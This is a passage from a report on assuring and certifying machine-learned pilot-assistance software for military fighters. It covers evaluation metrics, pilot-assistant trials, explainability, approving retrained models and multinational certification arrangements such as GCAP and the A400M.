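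The Ministry of Defence also requires an ethical risk rating, which determines who approves the project. The ministry's second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers approve projects rated critical, while the armed service can approve those rated moderate. The assessment toolkit is in Part 2, which is not public according to the AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, so a manufacturer has to ask a ministry contact for it.

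JSP 936 does not set a figure for how good tactical advice has to be, so a project can comply with a poor target if it states the target clearly and the people who own the risk accept it. In its cover note, the ministry calls the policy an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

#### Legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. F2 recommends defensive turns and cannot release weapons, so it probably needs little review. F1 is a harder case, because a pilot may use its ranking to decide which aircraft to shoot at. Lawyers would want to know how often F1 puts an airliner near the top of the list. The Ministry of Defence requires projects to take legal advice from the start, when it is still easy to change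 what F1 displays.

### Measuring advice when no single answer is right

#### Expert panels

The simplest test is to show experienced pilots a situation and compare their choice with F2's. But the pilots will disagree with each other. Suppose two instructors choose between four turns in 200 situations and agree in 64% of them. If they would agree 40% of the time by chance, because both favour certain turns, their agreement beyond chance is

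(0.64 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.4

where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If F2 agrees with each instructor in about 62% of situations, it is nearly as close to them as they are to each other, and a higher score would mean little.

A panel is more useful for finding bad advice than for identifying the best. The instructors can mark every turn they consider unacceptable, without knowing which one F2 chose. Situations in which they all reject F2's turn deserve investigation, but F2 is not necessarily wrong. In 2016, expert commentators at first thought that a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. F2 also learned by reinforcement, so it may have found a good tactic that the panel missed, or one that works only because of an error in its simulator.

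#### Simulated outcomes

Analysts can simulate each available turn many times from the same starting point and compare how often the fighter survives. Suppose it survives 90% of the time with the first turn, 88% with the second, 60% with the third and 30% with the fourth. An assistant that picks the 88% turn lowers the chance of survival by two percentage points, while one that picks the 30% turn lowers it by 60. Counting both choices as wrong would hide this difference. With 400 runs per turn, chance could easily account for the two-point gap, so the analysts should treat the best two turns as equally good. The results depend on how accurately the simulator models the missile.

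Survival can't be the only outcome measured, because an assistant that advised turning for home at the first radar warning would score very well. The customer should also record whether the fighter completed its mission, how much fuel it used and whether it ended up exposed to another threat. Reporting these results separately is better than combining them in one score, because their relative importance varies by mission.

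#### Stated confidence

F2 could show the pilot its estimated chance of success. The Ministry of Defence recommends measures of uncertainty that users can understand. Like F1's confidence scores, these estimates should be calibrated, meaning that they match actual results on average. But calibration alone is too easy to achieve. If the survival rate is 95% for the easier half of attacks and 75% for the harder half, an assistant that always states 85% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the pilot distinguish easy attacks from hard ones.

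The Brier score detects this. It averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for survival, 0 for a loss), so lower is better. Always stating 85% scores 0.1275, while stating 95% and 75% in the right cases scores 0.1175. A pilot under attack has no time to interpret percentages, so the display might mark advice below a set confidence as "uncertain". Testers should then check calibration separately for each type of missile, because F2 could be too confident about one and too cautious about another.

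### The better average and the worse assistant

Suppose the air force compares two candidates for F2, called A and B, in 10,000 simulated engagements. An older missile appears in 9,900 of them and a new one in 100, which roughly matches their proportions in the air force's recordings. Candidate A has learned a late, hard turn that the older missile cannot follow but the new one can.

| | Survival against the older missile | Survival against the new missile | Average in the test | Average if 30% of missiles are new |
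|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | 90% | 60% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Pilot with A | 96% | 40% | 95.4% | 79.2% |
| Pilot with B | 94% | 80% | 93.9% | 89.8% |

Candidate A wins the test by 1.5 percentage points, but against the new missile, pilots using A die more often than pilots with no assistant. An enemy who noticed this would fire the new missile whenever possible. Candidate B becomes the better choice once the new missile makes up more than about 4.8% of attacks, and at 30%, even pilots with no assistant do better than pilots using A.

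A smaller test might not have revealed the problem. In 1,000 engagements, the new missile would appear only ten times, and the difference between four survivors with A and six without it could easily be chance. The Ministry of Defence notes that training data may need to over-represent rare classes, and so may test data. The testers could run 1,000 engagements for each missile, then average the results using the mix of missiles expected in each of several plausible wars, instead of relying on the mix in old recordings.

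The ministry also accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. It allows the same argument from equivalence that the Military Aviation Authority allows. For candidate A, that argument holds for the test average but fails for the new missile, so the safety case should make the comparison missile by missile.

### Pilot and assistant together

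F2 does not fly alone, so its own score can mislead. Suppose F2 recommends a good turn 90% of the time and unaided pilots choose one 80% of the time. Pilots accept 85% of F2's good advice and 70% of its bad advice. When they reject advice, they have less time left and choose a good turn only 60% of the time. The share of good turns is then

0.9 × (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6) + 0.1 × (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.864

or about 86%, better than the pilots but worse than F2. If the pilots distrusted F2 and accepted only half of its good advice, the share would fall to about 74%, below what they achieve unaided.

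This pattern is common outside aviation. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks like F2's.

The customer therefore needs a trial in which the same pilots fly with and without F2, in random order. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement in survival from 80% to 86% would require about 600 engagements with F2 and 600 without, and more if results from the same pilot are similar. Repeating the trial for all 30 types of missile would take 36,000 piloted engagements, or 3,000 hours at five minutes each. The customer could reduce that number by measuring how pilots respond to advice in one large trial, building those responses into the simulation, and using pilots again only for the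 missiles where F2's advantage looks small. At least some of the opponents should know how F2 works and try to exploit it.

### What to tell the pilot, and when

EASA uses "operational explainability" for the information that helps users understand how a system reached its result. F2 must provide this information because it is a Level 1B function. Explanations should be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. An explanation is relevant only if it helps the pilot judge whether the advice is appropriate. EASA suggests including the system's goal, the factors it considered, the trade-offs it made and the sources of its data.

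Very little of this fits into three seconds. The time budget for F3 gave an attentive pilot one second to understand the advice, enough to read about four words. That is enough time for "Right, missile left", but not for a note that F2 chose the turn to save fuel, using a two-second-old radar track. EASA also wants tactical information to come early, preferably before the action, which is hard to reconcile with its doubts about real-time explanations in time-critical situations.

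The way out is to move most of the explanation to another time.

| Time | What the pilot learns about F2 |
|---|---|
| Training | How it usually chooses, and which missiles it handles badly |
| Approaching a known battery | The turn it would recommend if the battery fired, and why |
| Under attack | The turn, a reason of a few words, and a warning if confidence is low |
| After landing | A replay with the alternatives and their estimated chances |

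EASA calls what pilots learn in training "latent explainability", because they later use it to interpret the system's behaviour for themselves. The Ministry of Defence wants training to include edge cases that force users back to other ways of working. For F2, those cases would include attacks by the new missile, so that the pilot practises deciding when to ignore the advice. The preview near a known battery gives the pilot perhaps a minute to think instead of three seconds, but it must visibly change when the situation does, or the pilot may prepare for the wrong turn.

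A short reason can also be false. If a separate program generates "missile left" from the warning receiver's data, there may well be a missile on the left even though F2 chose the turn for some other reason. EASA expects applicants to ensure that explanations are valid. Testers could move the simulated missile to the other side and check that both the turn and the reason change. They should also include bad advice that comes with a reason in the pilot trial, since a plausible reason may persuade pilots to accept a turn they would otherwise have rejected.

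### A minimum set of evidence for F2

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, proposes organising evidence around explicit "assurance claims". This suits F2 because each claim can have its own test and judge. The thresholds below are invented, and a real customer would set them for its own aircraft and enemies.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible threshold | Judge |
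|---|---|---|---|
| F2 rarely recommends a much worse turn than the best available | Simulated outcomes of every turn, plus a blind panel | Gives up more than 20 points of survival in under 1 in 1,000 situations | Customer |
| F2 does not leave pilots worse off against any listed missile | At least 1,000 simulated engagements per missile, with measured pilot responses | No missile for which survival falls by more than 2 points, allowing for sampling error | Airworthiness authority |
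| F2's stated confidence is reliable | Calibration and Brier scores for each missile | Within 5 points of actual survival | Customer |
| Squadron pilots do better with F2 | Trial with and without F2, against informed opponents | At least 5 points more survival, with no loss of missions completed | Operational testers |
| Pilots can use the explanations | Changed-input tests, and bad advice with plausible reasons | No more bad advice accepted than without explanations | Both |

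A team outside the project should also spend a fixed period trying to make F2 fail, and report every failure it finds. Testers who find no negative evidence have probably not looked hard enough, according to the UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*.

The customer should put the thresholds into the contract before testing starts, while neither side knows which figures would suit it. Citing JSP 936 is not enough. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that JSP 936's duty to monitor performance does not yet translate into concrete contract terms. The contract should also cover partial failure. If F2 fails against only one missile, the makers could have it withhold advice whenever that missile appears, provided the aircraft can identify the missile in time. Otherwise, they have to retrain F2, and most of the evidence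 in the table then describes the earlier version, which will not be flown.

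## Approving retrained models and frequent software updates

Air forces will want to retrain the example assistant often, because enemies introduce new radars, missiles and tactics throughout a war. Each retrained network changes an approved design, so it needs approval before squadrons fly with it. The existing approval process works well when engineers can show which parts of the aircraft a change affects, but this is very hard to do after retraining.

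### Minor and major changes

Part 21, the EU's civil regulation on designing and producing aircraft, and EMAR 21, its military counterpart, class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major and normally needs the authority's approval. A manufacturer with an approved design organisation can usually classify changes and approve the minor ones itself, which saves a lot of time.

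The classification rests on an impact analysis, in which engineers list the requirements, code, hardware, safety claims and manuals that the change affects. They test the change, then rerun enough of the old tests to show that nothing else has become worse (regression testing). Correcting the colour of a symbol on F1's display might affect one module and 40 tests, while moving F1 to a faster processor affects much more, even if the network stays the same. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that EASA's concept papers call for an impact analysis whenever the onboard platform or the development environment changes, and that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

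Under the guidance that accompanies Part 21, a manufacturer could argue that a completely retrained F1 is a minor change. Where a failure would be serious, a change to level A or B code is major unless it only varies a parameter within a range that engineers have already verified. A change to level C code is major only if it is deep, such as a rewrite for a new processor. F1 would be at level C, and retraining changes its parameters but not its code. Under the general definition, however, the change looks major, because new rankings for many threats appreciably change how the assistant operates. The authority should treat at least the first few retrained versions as major changes, and the MCRI should record this.

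### Why new data changes old answers

Suppose a program predicts a threat score from one measurement by fitting a straight line to three examples. The measurements are 0, 1 and 2, and the correct scores are also 0, 1 and 2, so the line fits perfectly. The developers then add a fourth example, with a measurement of 3 and a score of 1. The best-fitting line becomes

score = 0.4 + 0.4 × measurement

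It gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 for the original examples, so one addition has changed all three old answers.

A network has many more parameters than a line and can fit a new example with less disturbance, but its answers still share parameters. If training takes one small step to reduce the error on a new example z, the output for an old example x changes by roughly

step size × error on z × (g(x) · g(z))

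Here g(x) lists how strongly each parameter affects the output for x. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The old output stays the same only if that sum is zero. Two engagements that a pilot would consider unrelated may depend on many of the same parameters, so engineers cannot tell from the new data which old rankings will change.

Training on the new data alone makes the problem worse. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a network sums that involved adding one, then adding two, and it lost most of the first set while learning the second. F1's makers should therefore retrain on the old and new data together, which preserves most, but not all, of the old behaviour. Their impact analysis has to assume that any ranking may have changed, but it can still establish limits on the consequences, because conventional software outside the network controls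 what the ranking can affect.

### Fixed models and monitoring in service

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. A manufacturer may use data from service to train a new version of a learned system, but every version must go through safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often the system can be updated, and wants assurance methods to include proportionate checks for revisions. Nobody could approve each version of a learning system, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA considers this a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, active monitoring or recurrent certification.

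EASA takes a similar position. Issue 2 covers models trained before they enter service. Discussing NPA 2025-07 with Halldale, EASA ruled out learning during operations in certified environments "at this stage" and said retrained models should be introduced through controlled, documented changes. Organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 3 adds a risk assessment that continues throughout service. In its September conference paper, EASA advises authorities to ask how an applicant will detect worsening performance, misuse and data drift (a gradual change in the inputs).

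The Military Aviation Authority sets no separate procedure for retrained models, so a British applicant would use the ordinary change process. The Authority's notice also recommends fixed models and monitoring in service.

None of these texts was designed to deal with an enemy who changes tactics every month. De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend continuous updates to defend against new threats and countermeasures, and accept that each offline update may need new certification, qualification or both. They expect military updates to be more frequent than civil ones and think ED-324/ARP6983 may need adjusting to allow for this. They do not specify the adjustments, but the most useful one would probably be a rule on how much evidence a developer can reuse.

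### Ways to speed up updates

Commercial software companies often release changes continuously, using a cycle called DevOps that combines development and operation. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) discusses this cycle for aviation AI. A fighter programme can gain some of the same speed only if it reduces how much evidence must be reviewed again for each release.

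#### Separating tactical and flight-critical software

On many aircraft, adding even a small function can require recertification because it might affect safety-critical software. Saab designed the Gripen E so that engineers can add tactical features without recertifying the rest of the software. By Saab's count, 10% of the code manages flight-critical functions and 90% is tactical. Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen* describes three layers: computers at the bottom, separate applications at the top, and between them a software platform that includes automatic tests and tools. During development flights, the aircraft runs prototype software alongside its flight-critical software, according to EDR Magazine's *Flexibility*. That arrangement probably helped Centaur fly so soon.

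Saab told reporters that it measures updates in days (Shephard Media, *Gripen fighter jet software update move faster than competitors, says Saab*). In an earlier article, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *How the Saab Gripen fighter can rapidly develop and deploy software* (2022), Saab predicted that updates to AI decision support would take hours to reach an entire fleet. These figures come from the manufacturer and seem to describe how quickly Saab can change and distribute software, not how quickly an authority can judge a retrained network.

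Separation suits F1, which reads flight data but never needs to write to the flight controls. Its makers could replace the network without retesting those controls. Separation keeps software faults from spreading, but it doesn't prevent bad advice. If F1 puts a missile fourth on its list, the pilot may make the wrong turn even though the flight controls are working. F3 benefits less because it has to send commands across the boundary, so every new version requires another review of the evidence about its monitor.

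#### Treating the model like a threat library

A radar warning receiver identifies a signal by comparing its frequency, pulse timing and scan pattern with entries in a library. Air force specialists update these libraries, generally without recertifying the receiver's program. An incident in 2022 showed why updates are needed, when F-35s flying near Ukraine failed to identify a missile system whose location was already known. Their wing commander, Craig Andrle, later suggested that the system's radar had been using a mode held in reserve for war.

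One good reason to follow this precedent is that the existing organisation already handles secret data, urgent requests and loading files onto aircraft. The technical comparison is weaker, because an engineer can read a library entry and check it against intelligence, but nobody can check a network's parameters that way. Adding a 31st entry to a library also leaves the other 30 unchanged, although similar entries may be confused with each other, whereas retraining a network may change all of its parameters.

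F1's makers could make it work more like a library by redesigning its inputs. They could give the network each missile's speed, range and turning ability from a table, instead of identifying the missile as one of 30 types. A new missile within the tested ranges would then need only a new table entry, much like varying a parameter within a verified range. The method would fail for a missile that behaves in a way the table does not describe, and the makers would still have to test unfamiliar combinations of values.

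#### Agreeing the procedure in advance

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry them out and test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

Aviation has a partial precedent. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on the evidence needed for a small DAL D network that recommends cruising altitudes, and that the agreement applies to several equipment standards. The agreement concerns initial approval, but a plan for updates to F1 could use the same approach. The plan would fix the network's size and inputs, the training method, the tests and the pass marks. A new sensor or a new kind of output would fall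 outside the plan and need a full application.

A plan lets people settle arguments in peacetime, when nobody is waiting for the software. It also gives the manufacturer a strong incentive to pass its own tests, so an independent team should hold the test data and replace them regularly. Small losses can also accumulate across releases. If the plan allows each release to perform one percentage point worse than the previous one against an old missile, ten releases that each lose half a point will all pass, despite a total loss of five points. The tests should therefore compare each release with the originally approved version as well as the previous one.

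#### Running in the background and rolling back

The aircraft can run a new version of F1 without showing its rankings to the pilot, while the old version stays in use. Analysts compare the two after each flight. According to mefby, EASA's draft of Issue 3 allows "shadow operations" of this kind to gather service experience. The fleet of 40 fighters assumed earlier would fly about 154 hours a week, which gives about 770 comparisons at five training engagements an hour. If the versions disagree in 2% of them, instructors have about 15 cases a week to review.

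Running the new network alongside the old one, while the pilot follows only the old one, exposes the new network to real sensors at little risk, provided it cannot slow down the computer running the old one. This method works less well for F2 and F3. Once the pilot follows the old version's turn, the aircraft is no longer where the new version would have taken it, so the recording cannot show how the new turn would have ended. Training flights may also never include the new threat that prompted the update.

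If a release causes trouble, ground crews can reload the previous version. The authority should approve this rollback in advance, including the combination of the old network with any other software that has changed since. Rolling back is quick, but it restores the weakness that the release was meant to correct. Rollbacks should happen on the ground so that a pilot in combat does not have to work out which version is ranking the threats.

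### A release of F1 for a new radar

Suppose an enemy introduces a missile battery with a new radar. The warning receiver matches the radar's signal to an older, slower missile among F1's 30 types, so F1 ranks the new missile too low.

The air force can make a temporary repair without retraining by adding the radar to the receiver's library as a 31st type. F1's monitor detects that this type is outside the network's domain, and the display switches to the basic ranking by arrival time. Pilots lose the learned ranking whenever that radar is on, but the missile is no longer ranked below a distant fighter.

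Meanwhile, F1's makers collect at least 1,000 examples of the new type, the minimum in the data requirements for its domain. Most come from simulation, because the air force has only a few recordings. The makers retrain on all the data and repeat the training several times to check that the results are stable.

| Evidence | What the release needs |
|---|---|
| Data | Checks on the new labels, and new counts for the whole domain |
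| Accuracy on the new type | A new test with at least 1,000 independent engagements |
| Accuracy on the 30 old types | All tests again, compared case by case |
| Proven properties, such as a nearer missile outranking an identical one farther away | All proofs again |
| Domain monitor and out-of-distribution detector | New settings and tests, since the old ones would reject the 31st type |
| Converted network on the aircraft's computer | Accuracy tests again, and a short timing check |
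| Unchanged display code and flight controls | Nothing beyond confirming that they are unchanged |
| F2 and F4 | Tests of how they respond to the new type |

In the last row, F1 may now rank the missile correctly while F2, which has never trained against it, recommends a turn suited to the older missile. Until the makers retrain F2, conventional software should withhold F2's advice on this missile and show "no advice" instead.

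#### How much regression to tolerate

Limits on new errors should depend on their consequences. A rule against any new errors would block almost every release, because even two training runs on the same data produce different mistakes, and many of the differences are harmless, such as two distant aircraft swapping places in the ranking. F1 might have to pass all 500 critical cases, such as ranking a missile in flight above a distant fighter, while its error rate on each old type could rise by at most one percentage point and never above the original target.

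Testers can check the one-point limit by running both versions on the same n cases. If the new version gets b cases wrong that the old one got right, and corrects c of the old one's errors, the 95% upper limit on the increase in the error rate is about

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c)/n

Suppose that in 1,000 cases with one old missile, the new version makes 9 new errors and corrects 4 old ones. The measured error rate rises by 0.5 percentage points, but the upper limit on the increase is 1.1, so the release has not met the requirement. If 5,000 cases give the same proportions, with 45 new errors and 20 corrections, the upper limit falls to about 0.8 and the release passes. As in the original tests, testers should set the number of cases beforehand.

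The air force may want to accept a larger loss against an old missile that it no longer expects to face. That is a decision about the mission, but the authority should still see the figures for that missile, because another squadron may face it.

#### Who signs and how long it takes

These durations are invented, but they show where the time goes.

| Step | Who signs | Days without a plan | Days with an agreed plan |
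|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the radar and collect data | Air force intelligence | 21 | 10 |
| Classify the change and analyse its impact | Manufacturer, with the authority's agreement if there is no plan | 42 | 1 |
| Retrain | Manufacturer | 3 | 3 |
| Rerun the tests | Independent test team | 14 | 4 |
| Check with pilots in a simulator | Customer | 14 | 3 |
| Run in the background | Customer | 28 | 7 |
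| Approve the design change | Authority, or the manufacturer under the plan | 56 | 3 |
| Brief the pilots and load the software | Armed service | 7 | 2 |
| Total | | 185 | 33 |

Retraining takes three days in either case, so a faster computer would save little time. Most of the time saved comes from settling the classification and the pass marks beforehand. No authority appears to have agreed to such a plan for a fighter, and an authority would probably want to approve several releases itself before letting the manufacturer sign them off.

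In an emergency, the air force could skip the background flights and accept the extra risk. It should record that as a decision by the commander responsible for the risk, with an expiry date, and not as evidence that the release is safe. Such a decision is less urgent because the basic ranking already gives pilots a usable list.

### What pilots need to know

Pilots learn from experience to predict what F1 will do, so an update can make their habits wrong even when it improves the network. The FAA regards educating users about a system's expected operation and malfunctions as part of the system's safety. A version number and a list of corrected faults would not give pilots that education.

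A useful briefing for this release might fit on one page. It would explain that the new missile ranks above aircraft more than 20 miles away, that F2 gives no advice against it, and that two older missiles may swap places in the ranking at long range. Pilots should then fly a few engagements in the simulator, including some in which the old and new versions produce different results. The cockpit should show the software version at start-up. Until the whole squadron has the update, two pilots in the same formation may see the same threats in a different order, so they need to compare versions before take-off.

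These demands limit how often updates are worthwhile. If each release takes 33 days, F1 could have 11 a year, and pilots might struggle to remember which behaviour was current. Combining minor improvements into two or three releases a year, and reserving urgent releases for new threats, would be better. A large improvement in F1 is also a reason to measure the pilots' miss rate again.

### Watching the new version

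After release, analysts should track F1's errors for each type of threat, the time it spends outside its domain and how often it disagrees with the warning receiver. Suppose they review 500 rankings a week and expect five (1%) to be wrong. If they investigate whenever they find 11 or more errors, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 1.4% of weeks. If the error rate triples, they have an 88% chance of noticing within a week.

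Someone outside the team that trained the network should decide the correct ranking in each reviewed case. The analysts need to choose cases at random, because if they review only the flights that pilots complained about, they will miss errors that no pilot noticed, which are the most dangerous kind. Their results will mostly concern familiar threats, since a squadron at peace seldom encounters an enemy's newest radar. The first real evidence about the 31st type may come from combat, so the air force should have analysts and a tested rollback ready before the first sortie against it.

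## Getting several nations to accept one certificate

If Britain, Italy and Japan build a fighter together and the UK's Military Aviation Authority approves F1 for it, Italy and Japan still have to decide whether their own pilots may fly with F1. A jointly built fighter has no single certifier because each state is responsible for its own military aircraft. The European Defence Agency's *Military Airworthiness*, a brochure from about 2013, attributes this to national sovereignty and adds that each EU state therefore wrote its own rules, which had little in common. An authority can use another authority's work, but it is still responsible if the aircraft crashes.

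### Common rules and recognition

The European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs) are the main attempt to align national rules. The MAWA Forum adapted them from EASA's civil rules, and EMAR 21 covers the certification of designs. A company that has arranged its evidence for one authority can adapt it for the next instead of starting again. But the EMARs are not binding and approvals remain national, as *A Common Language for Military Airworthiness* (Simmons, 2026) points out. Each state writes its own version and may leave parts out. In 2020, for instance, the UK decided not to adopt the two EMARs on licensing and training maintenance staff.

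A study for the European Defence Agency estimated that harmonised certification could cut a joint programme's development costs by at least 10% and its length by up to half. No jointly built fighter has gone through development since then, so the estimate has not been tested on one.

While the EMARs bring the rules closer together, recognition is about the authorities that apply them. Italy's military airworthiness authority, the DAAA, sets out the procedure in DAAA's *Recognition Between National Military Airworthiness Authorities* (2024), which it based on a European Defence Agency document. If Italy wanted to use a British approval of F1, the steps would be roughly these:

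1. The two authorities agree on the scope, including whether only Italy will recognise Britain or each will recognise the other.
2. The British authority answers a standard set of questions. Italy compares the answers with its own system, looking at legal powers, independence from the air force, staff, oversight of companies and record-keeping. It then places the British system in one of two tiers of similarity or, in extreme cases, refuses recognition.
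3. If the British system is in the higher tier, the authorities sign an arrangement for the particular aircraft, which governs the documents they will exchange.
4. Italy accepts each document as it stands or validates it, which normally means some further checking.

The second step is deliberately independent of any aircraft, so a place in the higher tier does not show that British staff can judge a neural network. Italy should ask about that in the third step. The procedure covers certificates and findings but not a company's proprietary data, so Italy might receive a finding that F1 meets its accuracy targets without the test cases behind it.

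If each of n authorities has to assess all the others, they need n × (n − 1) assessments, or 6 for three nations and 12 for four. Simmons would prefer states to adopt the EMARs so closely that recognition becomes largely unnecessary, as he says European civil authorities did with their common requirements in the 1990s. His firm advises on EMARs, so he has an interest in their spread, but the civil precedent is a good one. Adopting common rules would help less with F1, because the shared technical criteria do not yet cover trained models, so two states with identical rules could still reach different conclusions about the same network.

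Nations already share certification for simpler aircraft. The Netherlands certifies a pooled fleet of A330 tankers that several nations use. But those tankers derive from an airliner, and the nations in the pool do not each need their own secret version.

### Tornado, Eurofighter and A400M

Britain, West Germany and Italy developed the Tornado in the 1970s through a NATO agency. The agency managed the contracts, while each nation cleared the aircraft for its own service. In the 1990s, the agency merged with its Eurofighter counterpart to form NETMA, which now manages both aircraft for the governments.

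The four Eurofighter nations, including Spain, signed a joint "type acceptance" in June 2003, about four and a half years after Britain had originally planned to bring the aircraft into service. Certification was one of many causes of the delay. Capdevila Llompart notes that programmes of that generation often mixed certification with qualification, which makes it harder for one nation to accept another's safety findings without also accepting its views on the mission. National approvals continue alongside the joint agency. The list of approved design organisations in DAAA (2025) still includes the Eurofighter among the types those organisations work on.

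The nations also used the aircraft differently. The Royal Air Force declared its Eurofighters ready for ground attack in 2008, and Germany followed about a decade later. The gap had more to do with priorities and money than with safety, but it meant the same design had different approved uses in different countries.

Seven nations tried a more unified scheme for the A400M transport aircraft. EASA first certified the aircraft for civil use. A joint Certification and Qualification Committee, with specialists from the national authorities, then recognised the civil certificate and assessed the military additions. Test results could count towards both certification and qualification. According to the European Defence Agency, the committee's work led to a certificate of design, and each nation then issued its own military type certificate. Simmons says France's DGA took the lead in establishing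 the military certificate through the committee.

The scheme avoided much repeated work, but Capdevila Llompart describes several difficulties. The line between civil and military features was hard to draw, the unusual design led to many MCRIs, and the joint arrangements could conflict with nations' own regulations. The engine control software was also late, partly because its developers lacked the documentation that EASA required, and this contributed to a delay of nearly two years in the first flight. A military programme that promises civil evidence has to collect it from the start.

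In May 2015, an A400M crashed near Seville after three of its engines lost calibration data that their control computers needed. Britain, Germany and Turkey suspended flights, while France continued urgent missions. The four countries had the same design, a joint certificate and much the same information, but they did not all make the same decision.

| Programme | Joint body | Final approval |
|---|---|---|
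| Tornado | NATO agency, later NETMA | Each nation |
| Eurofighter | NETMA | Joint type acceptance, then each nation |
| A400M | Certification and Qualification Committee | Civil certificate from EASA, then national military certificates |

### After the joint FCAS fighter

France, Germany and Spain had planned to build a fighter together as part of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), along with drones and a data network. In June 2026, France and Germany decided not to build the fighter together, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*. The dispute was over how to divide the work, with Dassault reportedly wanting a larger share and Airbus an equal one (D'Urso, 2026, *France and Germany Set to End Future Combat Air System Program*). The project never left its technology phase, and its planned entry into service had already slipped from 2040 to at least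 2045.

Reports differ on how much of FCAS ended. Just before the announcement, D'Urso expected the whole programme to end. A few days later, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (Singsit, 2026) described only the fighter as having collapsed. That could leave the drones and the network as joint work, but their future is uncertain.

Airbus has formed a group with seven other German companies and a number of Spanish firms to continue work on a new fighter. If they build one, the German and Spanish authorities will each have to approve it. Both have written the EMARs into national rules, so they would start from similar procedures. France's most likely course is a national fighter led by Dassault, whose chief executive said in 2025 that the company could build one alone. The DGA could then certify it much as it did the Rafale, without needing a partner nation's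 agreement. Neither side appears to have published a certification plan.

### GCAP

The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is the British, Italian and Japanese project for a fighter to enter service in 2035. Its founding treaty, the *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), was signed in December 2023. It created GIGO, an international organisation made up of a steering committee and an agency that runs the programme.

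Under Article 11, the agency must comply with every member's regulatory requirements. Under Article 12, it coordinates airworthiness and qualification "in support of national regulations and requirements". The agency therefore has no certifying role, and the treaty does not create a joint certificate. The agency may also place contracts for features that only one or two of the nations want, so national versions of the assistant would be possible from the start. The treaty leaves many details to further arrangements between the governments.

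The industrial lead is Edgewing, a company owned in equal parts by BAE Systems, Leonardo and a Japanese firm. It will be the design authority, meaning the company responsible for the design, throughout the aircraft's life, and its work includes airworthiness and certification, according to Edgewing's *The ABC of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP)* (2026). Edgewing would prepare the evidence and the national authorities would judge it. Having one company answer to all three authorities should at least prevent three manufacturers from presenting different accounts of the same software. In July 2026, Edgewing received an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion to finish the concept phase and continue detailed design, Janes (2026) reported.

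The three nations' rules may be fairly close. Britain and Italy have both adopted EMAR 21, and Simmons cites a Dutch defence minister who named Japan among the countries "implementing or aligning with" the EMARs. That phrase could mean anything from full adoption to an early study. Britain may also have work to do on recognition, since its Military Aviation Authority listed the use of recognition among future considerations at a 2025 European Defence Agency conference.

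No certification plan for the GCAP fighter appears to be public, so it is unclear whether one authority will lead, whether the three partner nations will form a committee like the A400M's, and how they will treat machine-learned software.

#### Airbus and a possible fourth nation

In late October 2026, *Airbus and BAE reportedly set for talks over role in GCAP fighter* (Meier, 2026) reported that executives of the two companies were due to meet. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, then said that Airbus could join the GCAP consortium, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026). But *Airbus sondiert mögliche Rollen in GCAP-Konsortium* (2026) reports that Airbus does not want to be a junior partner. The company will follow the lead of the German and Spanish governments and is pressing for an early decision, according to Aviation Week's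 *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan*. No agreement appears to have followed. In July, Leonardo's chief had been cautious about German membership but had welcomed Canada as the programme's first observer, according to Shephard's *FIA 2026* (2026).

Airbus could join as a company and supply parts without changing who approves the aircraft. But Germany would need the unanimous consent of the three members to join the treaty as a state, and its authority would then have to approve the German aircraft. If Germany joined after the others had settled their MCRIs for the assistant, it would have to accept their terms or reopen them.

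### What learned software adds

Partner nations can share much of the evidence for conventional software, because reviewers in Rome and London can read the same requirements and code. But part of the evidence for F1 is in its training data, which a partner may not be allowed to see.

#### Secret training data

Each nation may hold recordings of enemy missiles that it will not show the others. The GCAP treaty requires common protection for classified information, but it does not oblige a member to share everything it has. Capdevila Llompart suggests federated learning as one way round this. Each nation trains a copy of the network at its own site and shares only the resulting parameters, and a coordinator averages them. The usual method gives more weight to nations with more examples. Suppose training sets one parameter to 0.40 in Britain, 0.10 in Italy and −0.20 in Japan, and the nations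 hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples. The shared value is

0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × (−0.20) = 0.25

The coordinator sends the averaged network back, and the nations repeat the process until it performs well.

Federated learning keeps each nation's recordings at home, but the shared updates can still reveal them, since researchers have reconstructed training images from such updates. A nation with few examples also has little influence on the network, even if its missile is the most dangerous. The greatest problem for certification is that no authority can inspect all the data. If Italian labels are wrong, British reviewers will see the network make odd mistakes but won't be able to check the labels that caused them.

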